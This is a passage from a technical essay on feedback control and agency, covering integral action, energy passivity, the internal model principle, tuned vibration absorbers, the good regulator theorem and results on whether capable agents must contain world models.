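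The deviations of the mass now depend on the roots of

$$s^3+4s^2+4s+1 = (s+1)(s^2+3s+1) = 0,$$

which are $-1$, $-0.382$ and $-2.618$. Every deviation is a sum of terms of the form $e^{st}$, one for each root, and since all three roots are negative, every deviation dies away. The system can come to rest only where $z$ has stopped changing, which requires $x=0$. There the forces balance only if $z$ equals the push. When the 2 N push begins, the mass moves about 0.41 m to the right in two seconds and then turns back. After ten seconds it is about 3 cm from zero, and the running total is approaching 2.

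The stored value thus records the disturbance. Someone who read $z=2$ from the computer's memory would know the strength and direction of the push, although the machine has no force sensor. The record takes time to update, so if the push stops after the mass has settled, the motor is still pushing left with 2 N, and the mass swings 0.41 m to the left before it returns to zero. The mass on the spring would simply go back from 0.5 m to zero.

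Åström and Murray prove that the offset disappears under much more general conditions. If the error and the controller's output both settle to constant values, the error must be zero, because otherwise the running total and the output would keep growing. The plant doesn't have to be linear, but the system does have to settle. A motor that can push with only 1.5 N will never balance a 2 N force, however large the total becomes. The internal model principle explains why integral action alone also fails to cancel a force that grows steadily or oscillates.

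The effect of memory is especially clear on a rough surface. Suppose there is no push, $z$ is zero, and friction of up to 3 N holds the mass at $x=0.5$. The present error produces a force of 2 N, which is too little to move the mass. But the running total adds half a newton every second, so after two seconds the mass breaks free, although nothing outside the controller has changed. A mass on a spring would stay stuck. Ruderman shows that the controlled mass then approaches its target by alternately sticking and slipping, in most cases infinitely many times.

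Friction also makes the record less exact. *Global asymptotic stability of a PID control system with Coulomb friction* (Bisoffi, Da Lio and colleagues, 2016) proves that the position error goes to zero while the running total may settle anywhere within an interval, because friction can make up the difference. With 3 N of friction and a 2 N push, $z$ could settle anywhere between $-1$ and 5.

Too much integral action destroys the attractor. If the gain is $k$ instead of 1, the system is stable only for $k$ between 0 and 16, according to a formula Hogan and Buerger give for this type of controller. At $k=16$ the equation factors into $(s+4)(s^2+4)=0$, and the mass swings forever with a period of about 3.1 seconds. Above 16 the swings grow, whereas a mass on a spring and damper always settles, however stiff the spring.

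### What the energy reveals

The growing swings need a supply of energy, which suggests a test. Control engineers call a system passive if it can never give out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has since received. The term "energy-passive" avoids confusion with passive attractors. Hogan, in *Interaction Stability*, compares the property to an account in which one can deposit any amount of energy but withdraw only what is there.

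The controller with integral action breaks this rule, as we can see by leaving out the mass and moving the motor's arm by hand. Pushing the arm 1 m to the right at a steady 1 m/s, starting from $x=0$ and $z=0$, takes about 6.2 joules. Holding it there for ten seconds takes no mechanical work, because the arm does not move, but the running total grows by 10. If the arm then moves back at the same speed, it delivers about 8.8 joules. A longer wait would yield more, whereas waiting does not increase the energy a real spring gives back.

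Engineers usually express the test in terms of impedance, the resisting force divided by the velocity when someone shakes a device at a steady frequency $\omega$. For the controller with integral action,

$$Z(i\omega) = 4-\frac{4i}{\omega}-\frac{1}{\omega^2}.$$

The imaginary part describes energy that the device stores and returns within each cycle, and the real part describes energy that it absorbs and does not return. The real part is $4-1/\omega^2$, which is negative below 0.5 radians per second, so the controller supplies net energy when a cycle lasts longer than about 12.6 seconds. If someone moves the arm back and forth at 0.25 radians per second, reaching 1 m on each side, the damping term absorbs 3.1 joules per cycle and the integral term supplies 12.6 joules.

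No assembly of springs, masses and dampers can copy this controller. Each of these parts is energy-passive, and Hogan and Buerger explain that a system built from them is also energy-passive if the connections add no energy. Otto Brune established the corresponding limit for electrical circuits, according to *Why RLC realizations of certain impedances need many more energy storage elements* (2016). The impedance of any passive network must be "positive-real", which implies, among other things, that its real part is never negative.

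Conversely, springs, dampers and inerters can reproduce any positive-real impedance that is a ratio of polynomials, by a theorem that Smith and Wang use in designing vehicle suspensions. (An inerter produces a force proportional to the relative acceleration of its two ends.) The energy test therefore separates linear controllers of this kind that a mechanical assembly can imitate from those that it can't.

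In a linear system, the disappearance of the offset is a sign that the energy test will fail. A linear energy-passive support that lets the mass move at all has finite stiffness against a constant push, so the push must shift the mass's resting place. The V-shaped groove can avoid this shift only because its pull is not proportional to displacement.

An experimenter could detect the extra energy by adding weight to the 1 kg mass. A heavier mass becomes unstable at a lower integral gain, and with a gain of 1 the limit is 16 kg in total. At exactly 16 kg, the mass oscillates forever at 0.5 radians per second, the frequency at which the controller neither absorbs nor supplies energy. Heavier masses oscillate more slowly, so the controller supplies energy to them and the oscillations grow. The real spring and damper would eventually bring a tonne to rest, and so would the motor without integral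 action.

Colgate and Hogan (1988) showed in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems* that a machine is certain to remain stable in contact with every energy-passive object only if it is energy-passive itself. In principle, testing the machine with every possible spring and every possible mass would reveal whether it is energy-passive, but an experimenter who tried masses only up to 10 kg would see nothing unusual about the controller with integral action.

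The test also works in only one direction, because a system that passes may still have a controller. The motor that produces $-4x-4v$ has an impedance of $4-4i/\omega$, whose real part is 4 at every frequency. It may be drawing current from a battery the whole time, but at the point where the mass is attached it looks as energy-passive as the spring and damper. Cutting the motor's power would reveal the controller, but that means interfering with the mechanism instead of pushing on the mass.

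A motor imitating a damped spring may be distinguishable from a real one at high frequencies. Its digital controller holds the force constant between readings, so it always responds slightly late. *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, by Roberts, Moore and Colgate, analyses how much physical damping such a device needs in order to be energy-passive. If the computer reads the position a thousand times a second and estimates velocity from the difference between successive readings, the motor would need slightly more than 4 N s/m of physical damping, about as much as it is imitating. Without any, it would add energy to vibrations faster than about 250 cycles per second. A faster computer would raise that threshold, so a well-made imitation could go undetected by any given instrument.

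Failing the test does not prove that a system has a controller either, because the system's energy source may not respond to any measurement. A steady wind keeps a flag flapping even though no part of the flag senses its position.

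## What does the internal model principle prove?

Integral action lets the motor hold the 1 kg mass at zero against any steady push that the motor is strong enough to balance, but it cannot hold it there if the push keeps changing. Suppose the push grows by 0.5 N every second. The running total $z$ has to grow at the same rate, and because $z'=x$, this happens only while the mass is half a metre from zero, so the mass settles there. With only the spring and damper, the mass would keep drifting away at 12.5 cm per second.

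Integral action makes the mass swing farther when the push is $\sin t$ newtons, which completes a cycle every 6.3 seconds. The mass swings 0.2 m to each side with the spring and damper alone, and 0.236 m with integral action added. The running total lags a quarter of a cycle behind the position, so the force it adds points the same way as the velocity and cancels a quarter of the damping.

The internal model principle explains both failures. Roughly, a controller that removes a disturbance completely, and still does so when the plant changes a little, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Some researchers have read this as a proof that good control requires a model of the world. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani mentions a paper of advice for new robotics students that cites the principle and the related good regulator theorem as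 showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. If this reading is right, a thermostat might differ from a ball in having an internal model.

### An oscillator in the loop

To cancel the oscillating push, the computer needs an oscillator of the same frequency. Let it store a number $w$ that obeys

$$w'' + w = x,$$

and let it command the force $-4x-4v+3w$. While the mass is away from zero, the error drives $w$, much as a parent's pushes drive a swing. When the mass is at zero, $w$ oscillates by itself at 1 radian per second. The deviations of the whole system depend on the roots of

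$$(s+2)^2(s^2+1)-3=(s^2+s+1)(s^2+3s+1)=0,$$

which all have negative real parts, so every deviation dies away. What remains is $x=0$ and $3w=-\sin t$. The motor now cancels the push exactly, although the error that reaches the computer is zero.

The oscillator is necessary because a controller that receives only the error has no input once the error is zero. It must then produce the oscillating counterforce by itself, and a linear system can do that only if it contains an oscillator of that frequency. Integral action is the simplest case. A steady push obeys $d'=0$, and so does the running total when the error is zero. A push that grows steadily obeys $d''=0$, so the controller needs a second running total that adds up the first.

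Francis and Wonham proved the general result for linear systems with any number of inputs and outputs in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975). Later writers often cite a companion paper, *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). The theorem says that a regulator that remains stable and keeps the error at zero under small changes in the system's parameters must use feedback of the regulated variable. The feedback loop must also contain a model of the dynamics behind the disturbance or the changing reference, with extra copies if there are several variables to regulate. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen state that a controller that stabilizes the system by error feedback regulates it robustly if and only if it contains this model. They divide such a controller into a part that contains the model and a part that stabilizes the system. In the example,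 $3w$ comes from the first part and $-4x-4v$ from the second.

The theorem would be false without the robustness requirement. A force sensor could measure the push, and the motor could apply the opposite force without any oscillator. But if the motor were 1% weaker than the value programmed into the computer, 1% of the push would remain, and the mass would swing 2 mm for every newton. The controller with the oscillator still brings the error to zero with this weaker motor. It also works for any mass, whereas the controller with integral action became unstable above 16 kg.

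But the model is very narrow. The controller's design includes the frequency of the push, but only the current motion of $w$ records its strength and timing. A push at 1.1 radians per second moves the mass 5.7 cm for every newton. A steady push of 1 N moves it a metre, four times as far as it would move the mass on the original spring. The controller would need a running total as well as an oscillator to handle both steady and oscillating pushes.

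### The abstract theorem

The argument about zero error does not depend much on springs or forces. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) extended it to abstract automata, which move from one state to another in discrete steps. A later note, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), gives a version that uses only sets and functions.

Imagine a ring of twelve squares, numbered 0 to 11. A target moves one square clockwise at every step. A chaser waits on its square while the target is elsewhere, and moves one square clockwise whenever the two are on the same square. If the target is on square $i$ and the chaser on square $j$, the rule is

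$$(i,j)\mapsto\begin{cases}(i+1,\;j+1)&\text{if } i=j,\\(i+1,\;j)&\text{if } i\neq j,\end{cases}$$

where the count starts again at 0 after 11. The target is the environment and the chaser is the controller.

The good set consists of the states that count as success, here the 12 states out of 144 in which $i=j$. The theorem assumes that the whole system settles into a part of the good set and never leaves it. The chaser satisfies this assumption, because the target reaches the chaser within 11 steps from any starting position and the two then move together.

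The theorem also requires the controller to be autonomous inside the good set, meaning that its present state determines its next one. This condition is meant to capture error feedback. If the controller receives only an error signal and the error is zero, nothing from outside affects it. On the ring, a chaser that shares square 5 with the target will be on square 6 at the next step.

The last condition, detectability, requires any two different settled states of the whole system to produce different future sequences of controller states. Someone who knows the rules could then tell the two apart by watching only the controller. This excludes a controller that does the same thing whatever the environment is doing. The chaser meets the condition immediately, since in the good set its position is also the target's position.

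It follows that no two settled states of the whole system share a controller state. Suppose that two settled states $a$ and $b$ did share one. Both are in the good set, so by autonomy their controller states would also match after one step. The system would still be in the good set in both cases, so the controller states would match after every later step too. The two sequences of controller states would be identical, and by detectability $a$ and $b$ would be the same state.

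In Wonham's setup, each state of the environment has exactly one settled state, so each environment state corresponds to its own controller state. The controller's rule then reproduces the environment's rule. On the ring, both rules are "move one square clockwise". If the target started to move anticlockwise, the chaser would meet it only once every 11 steps, because after each meeting the chaser would move off in the wrong direction.

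The proof is short because the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. Autonomy and detectability together imply the one-to-one map, and given that map, the controller's states must change in step with the environment's. One could almost treat the theorem as a definition of "internal model". It still has some use as a theorem, because engineers can check autonomy and detectability separately without first looking for a model.

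Wonham also gives a stronger version that derives autonomy from robustness instead of assuming it. If regulation remains perfect while the parameters of the plant and the environment vary over a rich enough range, the controller's next state must depend only on its present state. This corresponds to the linear result, in which robustness ruled out the force sensor.

### Which controllers the theorem covers

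Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, separate the assumptions more carefully. They begin with an environment, a plant and a controller, and assume that the complete system has an attracting set within the good states, which it enters after a finite number of steps from any starting state and never leaves. The theorem therefore assumes that regulation succeeds. It describes the controller after the system has settled and does not explain how the system got there.

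The controller responds to the plant when something goes wrong, so as a whole it is not autonomous. Baltieri and colleagues therefore consider only the controller states that occur in the attracting set, and assume that these follow a rule that needs no input. They call the result the "autonomous attracting controller", and only this part has the model. For the chaser, this part is the rule "move one square clockwise", without the instruction to wait for a target that is elsewhere.

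Baltieri and colleagues prove that the autonomous attracting controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. To reach Wonham's conclusion that the controller models the environment, they must also assume that each environment state occurs in exactly one settled state of the whole system. They regard this assumption as strong and hard to motivate. Their definition of a model is looser than Wonham's, because several states of the modelled system may correspond to one state of the model. The model is a mapping that someone outside the system can describe, and it need not be a separate mechanism within the controller.

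Baltieri and colleagues also show that such a model can always be interpreted in terms of beliefs. One can read each controller state as the set of world states compatible with it. A chaser on square 5 would then "believe" that the target is on square 5. These beliefs change correctly over time but never depend on an observation. They describe this as a rather simplistic case of Bayesian filtering, which tracks a changing hidden state by combining predictions with evidence.

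Many real controllers violate the autonomy condition. Baltieri and colleagues give the example of a controller that must keep a noisy system within some margin of its reference. It has to react to the noise even while the system is within that margin. A household thermostat violates the condition even without noise. Suppose the good set contains all temperatures from 19.5 to 20.5 °C. If the heater is on at 19.6 °C, it will stay on for a while, but if it is on at 20.5 °C, it is about to turn off. The switch's current position does not determine its next one, so the theorem does not apply.

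By contrast, the room with the jammed switch satisfies every condition if the weather is constant and we choose 35 °C as the good temperature. The environment and the switch then have one state each, so the map between them is trivially one-to-one. If we used the theorem as a test for error-correcting control, the broken thermostat would pass and the working one would fail. Wonham suggests that similar results may hold for "bang-bang" control, the on-off kind that thermostats use, but does not prove one in the 2018 note.

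### Clocks and rocks

A system can also have a model of another by accident. Two accurate clocks in different towns each have a model of the other in the theorem's sense, because we can work out the reading of one from the reading of the other, now and at every later time. But if someone moves the hands of one clock, the other does not respond.

The clocks qualify only if the theorem is about a system that has always been in the good set. Wonham's 2018 version requires the settled states to attract every state of the system, an assumption Wonham calls crucial. If every combination of readings counts as a possible state, the clocks fail this requirement, because two clocks that disagree by ten minutes will disagree forever, so their agreement is not an attractor.

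Thobani's beach rock is a more elaborate accident. Waves hit a beach once an hour and alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws a rock far up the beach, while a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock stays where it lands. It is slightly radioactive, so its declining activity shows how many hours have passed. An observer can work out the height of any later wave from the rock's location and activity. If the rock is on the beach, waves are high at even hours and low at odd hours, and the pattern is reversed if it is on the seabed.

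If we group the rock's states by the wave that accompanies them, each group matches exactly one wave, and the groups alternate as the waves do. Thobani shows that the same method works for anything that contains a clock and a lasting trace of the environment's initial state. Regrouping its states can then produce a "model" of any environment that follows a fixed rule.

Thobani doubts that a person could use the rock to predict waves, because the clock passes through infinitely many states and the list of states in each group would be endless. This seems too pessimistic for waves that alternate, since a person need only work out whether the number of hours is odd or even. His other objection, that the rock itself does nothing with the information, is stronger. Like the clocks, the rock also fails to recover from a disturbance. If a child carries it from the beach to the water, its location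 will indicate the wrong waves from then on. The rock meets Wonham's stability condition in Thobani's analysis because he reads the condition as requiring only that the environment's state determine the controller's, which is weaker than requiring an attractor.

### The bicycle spring

Thobani's example of a bicycle with a suspension spring does not depend on a coincidence. The ground under the front wheel is the environment, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. The good states are those in which the ground is level. Thobani stipulates that each change in the ground's height is half the previous one, until the changes fall below a threshold and the ground stays flat. For example, if the ground first rises by 0.8 cm, it then rises by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 cm and no further. The spring's length is supposed to depend one-to-one on the height of the ground, so the spring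 qualifies as a model of the terrain.

The physics in Thobani's example needs a correction, because on level ground the spring carries the same weight at any altitude and so returns to the same length on a high plateau as on a low one. The example works if the spring is instead squeezed between the ground and a beam at a fixed height, since the height of the ground then determines the spring's length. This spring also recovers from interference, because it returns to that length after someone pulls on it.

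All the information a spring carries about the ground comes from the ground at that moment. It can't be disconnected and used to predict the terrain ahead, which Thobani gives as a reason for denying that it is a genuine model. The spring still meets the autonomy condition, because that condition concerns what one could calculate from the controller's state, not what causes the controller to change. The same confusion can arise with the ring, where a chaser that watched the target and copied every move would behave inside the good set exactly like one that moved clockwise without looking. To tell them apart, one would have to change the target's course, which only the watching chaser would follow.

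The spring does not regulate much, though. In Thobani's setup, the system reaches the good states because the road flattens out, and it would reach them without the spring.

### A passive device that contains the model

The tuned vibration absorber, in use for over a century, is a much more serious counterexample. It is a small weight on a spring, which engineers attach to a machine that shakes at a constant frequency. According to Habib, Frahm proposed it in 1909. If the weight and spring have the right natural frequency, the weight swings and the machine stands still. The absorber has no sensor, computer or power supply.

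To build one for the 1 kg mass, remove the motor and connect the mass to the wall with a spring of 1 N/m and a damper of 4 N s/m. Then attach a 3 kg weight to the mass with a second spring, of 3 N/m. Let $y$ be the displacement of the weight. Newton's second law gives $3y''=3(x-y)$ for the weight, and the two equations become

$$x''+4x'+4x-3y=d,\qquad y''+y=x.$$

These are the equations of the motor with the oscillator, with $y$ in place of $w$. When the push is $\sin t$, the weight eventually swings a third of a metre to each side in opposition to the push, and its spring exerts exactly the force that the motor exerted. If someone changes the strength or timing of the push, the mass moves again, this changes the weight's swing, and the error disappears again. The absorber works for any main mass, for the same reason that the motor's controller does.

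The condition for choosing the weight and spring is another form of the internal model principle. *Tuned Dynamic Vibration Absorber*, a page from an online engineering laboratory, derives it as $\omega^2=k_2/m_2$, where $\omega$ is the frequency of the push, $k_2$ is the stiffness of the absorber's spring and $m_2$ is its mass. Here both sides equal 1. *Some Studies on Dynamic Vibration Absorbers* starts from a general force $F(t)$ and shows that an absorber can keep the machine completely still only if $F''+p^2F=0$, where $p$ is the absorber's own natural frequency. The disturbance must therefore obey the same law of motion as the absorber.

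The absorber has the same limits as a narrow internal model. Ormondroyd and Den Hartog's *The Theory of the Dynamic Vibration Absorber* explains that an undamped absorber completely removes vibration at its own frequency but creates two other speeds at which the machine vibrates strongly. It therefore suits only machines that run at a constant speed. Damping the absorber makes it useful over a range of speeds but makes the cancellation imperfect.

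An energy-passive device can eventually stop an oscillating push from moving the mass, but no linear energy-passive device can remove the offset from a constant push. An energy-passive support can have infinite impedance at one non-zero frequency, and the absorber has it at 1 radian per second. The oscillating push sets the absorber's 3 kg weight swinging. The weight needs only about 0.17 joules, which it receives during the first few swings of the mass.

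Engineers also build active absorbers. In *Integrated design of system structure and delayed resonator*, Peichl, Kuře and colleagues (2025) study one that delayed feedback turns into a perfect oscillator at the disturbance frequency. The active absorber has a feedback controller in the ordinary sense, but the passive version already contains the model that the theorem requires.

### Can a stronger theorem exclude the absorber?

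Researchers who hoped to use the internal model principle to solve the agent-like structure problem have suggested seven ways to strengthen it. The most relevant is to require that changes in the environment cause changes in the controller's model. This excludes the clocks, and the rock after the first wave. Requiring the system to recover from bad states also excludes them. Another suggestion is to represent the controller's actions explicitly and require that they make a difference, which excludes the bicycle spring as Thobani describes it.

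The absorber meets all of these requirements. A change in the push reaches it through the motion of the mass, and it recovers from any disturbance of its own swing. Its actions make a difference, because without it the mass would swing 0.25 m to each side.

Two other suggestions would extend the theorem to more systems. If the theorem allowed a controller to keep responding to its surroundings inside the good set, it might apply to a thermostat. Adding randomness would make such responses necessary, because a chaser that always moved clockwise would soon lose a target that turned back at random. Such a theorem would be more relevant to agents, which have to act in an uncertain world, but it would not obviously exclude an absorber.

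The remaining suggestions are to require a model of the bad states as well as the good ones, and to set a higher standard for the behaviour that counts as agent-like. These might exclude the absorber, but they would then exclude the motor's controller too. If we describe both systems by the position and velocity of the mass and the state of the oscillator, they follow the same equations from every starting state. Any condition that refers only to those states and equations therefore includes both systems or excludes both. To distinguish them, we have to consider something the description leaves out, such as the sensor or the battery.

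The linear theorem still holds up as engineering. It describes regulators that people build, and a designer can use it to work out what to add when a machine has to resist a new kind of disturbance. Its assumptions also fit that setting, because the designer chooses the error signal, knows which part is the controller, and wants the machine to keep working as its parts wear. Even there, perfect regulation is an idealization, since the error in a linear system usually approaches zero without reaching it. Wonham's claims for the abstract version are also modest. The 2018 note describes the principle as a crude representation of "primitive" intelligence and leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

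The converse inference, from an internal model to a controller or an agent, is a mistake. Thobani proposes to block it with a stricter notion of a model, by which a genuine model makes predictions that an agent or a controller can use to guide its behaviour. The ability to run without input might also matter, although he doubts that complete independence from input is necessary.

The absorber does surprisingly well on the second point. If someone holds the 1 kg mass still, the weight keeps swinging in time with the push, so an observer who can't see the push can predict it from the weight. It is harder to decide whether the absorber uses the prediction. The motor's computer reads $w$ and sets the force accordingly, whereas in the absorber the weight's displacement stretches a spring, which exerts the force. If only the computer uses a prediction, we need to know how reading $w$ differs from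 stretching a spring. The 1943 definition of goal-directed behaviour had the same difficulty with the word "signal", and the internal model principle does not resolve it.

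## Must every good regulator contain a model?

The best-known claim that good control requires a model comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), published a few years before the internal model principle. Conant and Ashby argued that regulating a complex system, such as the traffic around an airport, requires building a model of it. They expected this result, now called the good regulator theorem, to guide brain research too, because a brain that keeps its owner alive is a regulator. Thobani mentions psychologists who cite the theorem as proof that brains need internal models that let them simulate possible futures. If it did prove this, one might tell a controller from a passive attractor by looking for the model.

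### The theorem in a small table

The theorem concerns three variables. $S$ is the state of the system that the regulator must cope with, $R$ is what the regulator does, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. $S$ is the state of the bird and the gun, $R$ is what happens in the hunter's brain, and $Z$ is whether the shot hits.

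For a smaller example, suppose a caretaker looks at the weather each morning and chooses a heater setting, and the weather and the setting together determine the temperature of a room at noon.

| Setting ($R$) | Cold (half of all days) | Mild (a quarter) | Warm (a quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C |
| Low | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C |
| High | 20 °C | 25 °C | 30 °C |

Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of $Z$ is as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is:

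$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$ and the unit is the bit. If the caretaker always chooses "low", the room is at 15 °C on half the days, 20 °C on a quarter and 25 °C on a quarter, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. If the caretaker chooses "high" on cold days, "low" on mild days and "off" on warm days, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero. No other rule does as well, because 20 °C is the only temperature that appears in all three columns.

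According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator produces events $R$ that are related to the events $S$ in the system by a mapping $h: S \to R$, so the system's state fully determines the regulator's action. An optimal regulator minimizes $H(Z)$, and the simplest one has no unnecessary randomness. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because $h$ maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

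The proof begins with the lemma that an optimal regulator never randomizes between actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose the caretaker chose "low" on half of the cold days. The room would then be at 15 °C on a quarter of all days and at 20 °C on the rest, so the temperature would have an entropy of 0.81 bits. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so this rule is not optimal.

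An optimal regulator may still randomize between actions that have the same result. If the building also has a stove that warms the room exactly as much as the heater does on "high", the caretaker could toss a coin to choose between them on cold days. Always using the heater would give the same temperatures. Removing every such coin toss leaves a function from $S$ to $R$.

### Why the title claims too much

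The caretaker who tosses a coin is a good regulator whose actions are not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but say these are merely more complex than they need to be. Thobani points out that the proof shows only that if a good regulator exists, some good regulator is a function of $S$. He also doubts that this one is always the simplest to build, since removing the noise from a machine may take more work than leaving it in.

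The mathematician John Baez, quoted in a reader's comment on Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), got stuck on the original paper's nonstandard notation and unclear hypotheses, and derived his own version. Wentworth is more critical, writing that the claim in the original paper's title is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them.

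One reason is that any function counts as a model, even a constant one. Thobani imagines a golfer whose putter can point anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees. $S$ is the location of the hole, $R$ is the angle of the putter and $Z$ is whether the ball goes in the hole. The green slopes so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's location because it is the same for every location. A golfer who looked for the hole and aimed at it would do no better. Every putt starts within the hole's basin of attraction, so the slope brings the ball to the hole whatever the putter's angle, but the fixed putter still counts as a model under the theorem.

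A function can also be a poor sign of a model for the opposite reason. In Conant and Ashby's opening discussion, the regulator receives information about disturbances, but as Wentworth notes, their proof lets it respond directly to $S$. A device that copied the weather to its output would therefore count as a model of the weather, even though it would not need to infer anything.

A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. A reader of Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Cleaning only works some of the time, so it makes the condition of the streets less predictable. A regulator that does nothing guarantees streets full of rubbish, and so achieves the lowest entropy. Wentworth replied that one can redefine the outcome so that low entropy goes with high utility, for example by attaching more random coin flips to worse results. Another reader found that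 this construction needs a correction for how probable each result is.

Conant and Ashby did not have thermostats mainly in mind. They distinguish regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance from regulation that responds to an error, and call the second kind "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Their example is a cow in a cold wind. A centre in its brain generates heat when the blood cools, but nerves in the skin detect the cold air earlier, so the cow can respond before its blood temperature drops. The caretaker who looks at the weather also responds to the cause, whereas a thermostat, like the brain centre, must wait for an error, so the entropy of the room's temperature can't fall to zero. Conant and Ashby say that the theorem holds for this case too, but the more interesting kind of modelling they describe requires the regulator to receive the same input as the system.

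### When a regulator has to remember

Wentworth also proposed conditions under which a regulator must have a model. He first gives the regulator only evidence about $S$ and judges it by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes it brings about. Suppose two different weather reports both imply a 40% chance of frost. The best response to both is the same, so an optimal regulator that doesn't vary its response needlessly responds only to the probability. It behaves as if it calculated the probability and then discarded the report.

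Wentworth was not sure that this also holds when the aim is low entropy, because what the regulator does after one report affects which action is best after another. Harwood (2025) proved that it does in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Suppose the regulator randomizes between two actions after some report, while the rest of its behaviour stays fixed. The distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the two it would get by always taking one action or the other after that report. A mixture of two different distributions has a higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so always taking one of the two actions must be better than randomizing. The same argument applies to two reports that imply the same probabilities. Harwood stresses that the result is about inputs and outputs, and requires only that the regulator's internal structure be compatible with them.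 In some settings the best regulator still gives the same output for every input.

Wentworth's main result therefore adds memory. The regulator receives one piece of information early and must store something from it. It acts only after a second piece arrives and determines which task it faces.

Suppose the caretaker reads the forecast in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague on the night shift. The forecast implies a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of frost, and a frost in an unheated building causes £100 of damage. If heating always costs £50, the colleague should heat only when the chance is 80%, so two notes are enough. If the cost may turn out to be either £50 or £20, the colleague should also heat at 40%, but only when heating costs £20. Each probability now requires a different plan, so the caretaker needs three notes.

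Wentworth requires that whenever two pieces of early information imply different probabilities for $S$, the best actions differ for some later task. An optimal regulator then can't store the same thing in both cases. If it must also store as little as possible, it stores the same thing whenever the probabilities are the same. Its memory therefore corresponds one-to-one with the probability distribution over $S$, and in this sense it has a model.

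All the conditions matter. A colleague who could read the original forecast would need no note, and a caretaker with plenty of paper could copy out the whole forecast without interpreting it. A thermostat doesn't have to carry information forward in this way, because it can read the current temperature whenever it acts. The note can also leave out anything that doesn't affect the heating decision. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that regulators need to model only the outcomes they care about, and Wentworth agreed that this holds for the original theorem and, at least to some extent, for his own.

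Another reader objected that the memory alone does not contain the probabilities. The caretaker's notes could read A, B and C. If forecast B implied a 30% chance of frost instead of 40%, the notes and the decisions would stay the same. From the colleague's decisions we can work out only that B implies a chance of frost between 20% and 50%. With more possible heating costs, we could narrow the range. The reader concluded that the whole regulator, including its rule for acting, has to encode the probabilities.

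### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses choices between alternatives in a similar way. Its environment has a finite number of states, and any state can be reached from any other. The agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. An agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action.

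A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then raising the alarm, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then estimate any of the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If the true probability is $p$, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

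$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $p=\tfrac12$ and an agent that does as well as possible, the error is at most 7 percentage points with goals of depth 101 and at most 0.7 points with goals of depth 10,001. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the error at depth 101 is still at most 10 points.

For example, suppose a lever works with unknown probability $p$. The agent may press a red button and try to have the lever work at most $k$ times in 20 pulls, or press a green button and try for more than $k$. Nothing it does later can change the odds, so it should choose the more likely result. If $p=0.35$, the probability of at most six successes is 42%, and of at most seven, 60%. A perfect agent therefore presses green for $k=6$ and red for $k=7$. An observer who finds where the agent switches from green to red can infer, without ever pulling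 the lever, that it works about a third of the time.

The same paper shows that longer goals are essential. A myopic agent's goals depend only on what happens immediately after its first action. Even if the agent is optimal for every such goal, its choices put no useful limits on any individual transition probability. We may learn from them that one action is at least as good as another, but not how likely either is to work.

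The theorem doesn't apply to a ball in a bowl because nobody can give the ball a goal as an input. One can turn a thermostat's dial, but each setting only specifies a temperature to hold, and the thermostat never has to choose between two long sequences of steps. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in either.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could achieve deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the depth of goal that an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4%. The method recovered accurate models even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. This is encouraging,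 although a useful robot would work in an environment with far more than 20 states.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that pressed red or green by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the lever.

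For agents that do not randomize, Cifuentes also found that goals with only two alternatives are enough. For example, one can ask the agent to choose between one success and several failures in a row. If $p=0.35$, the agent should prefer one success (35%) to three failures (27%), but two failures (42%) to one success. These two answers alone show that $p$ is between 0.318 and 0.382.

Cifuentes also removed the assumption that the agent can see the state of its environment. The result holds even if all states look the same, because the goals have no time limit. After the first button, an agent can do as well as any other agent by moving at random, so it needs to know the probabilities only to choose the button. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if the agent has to hurry, and that it does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to the true states.

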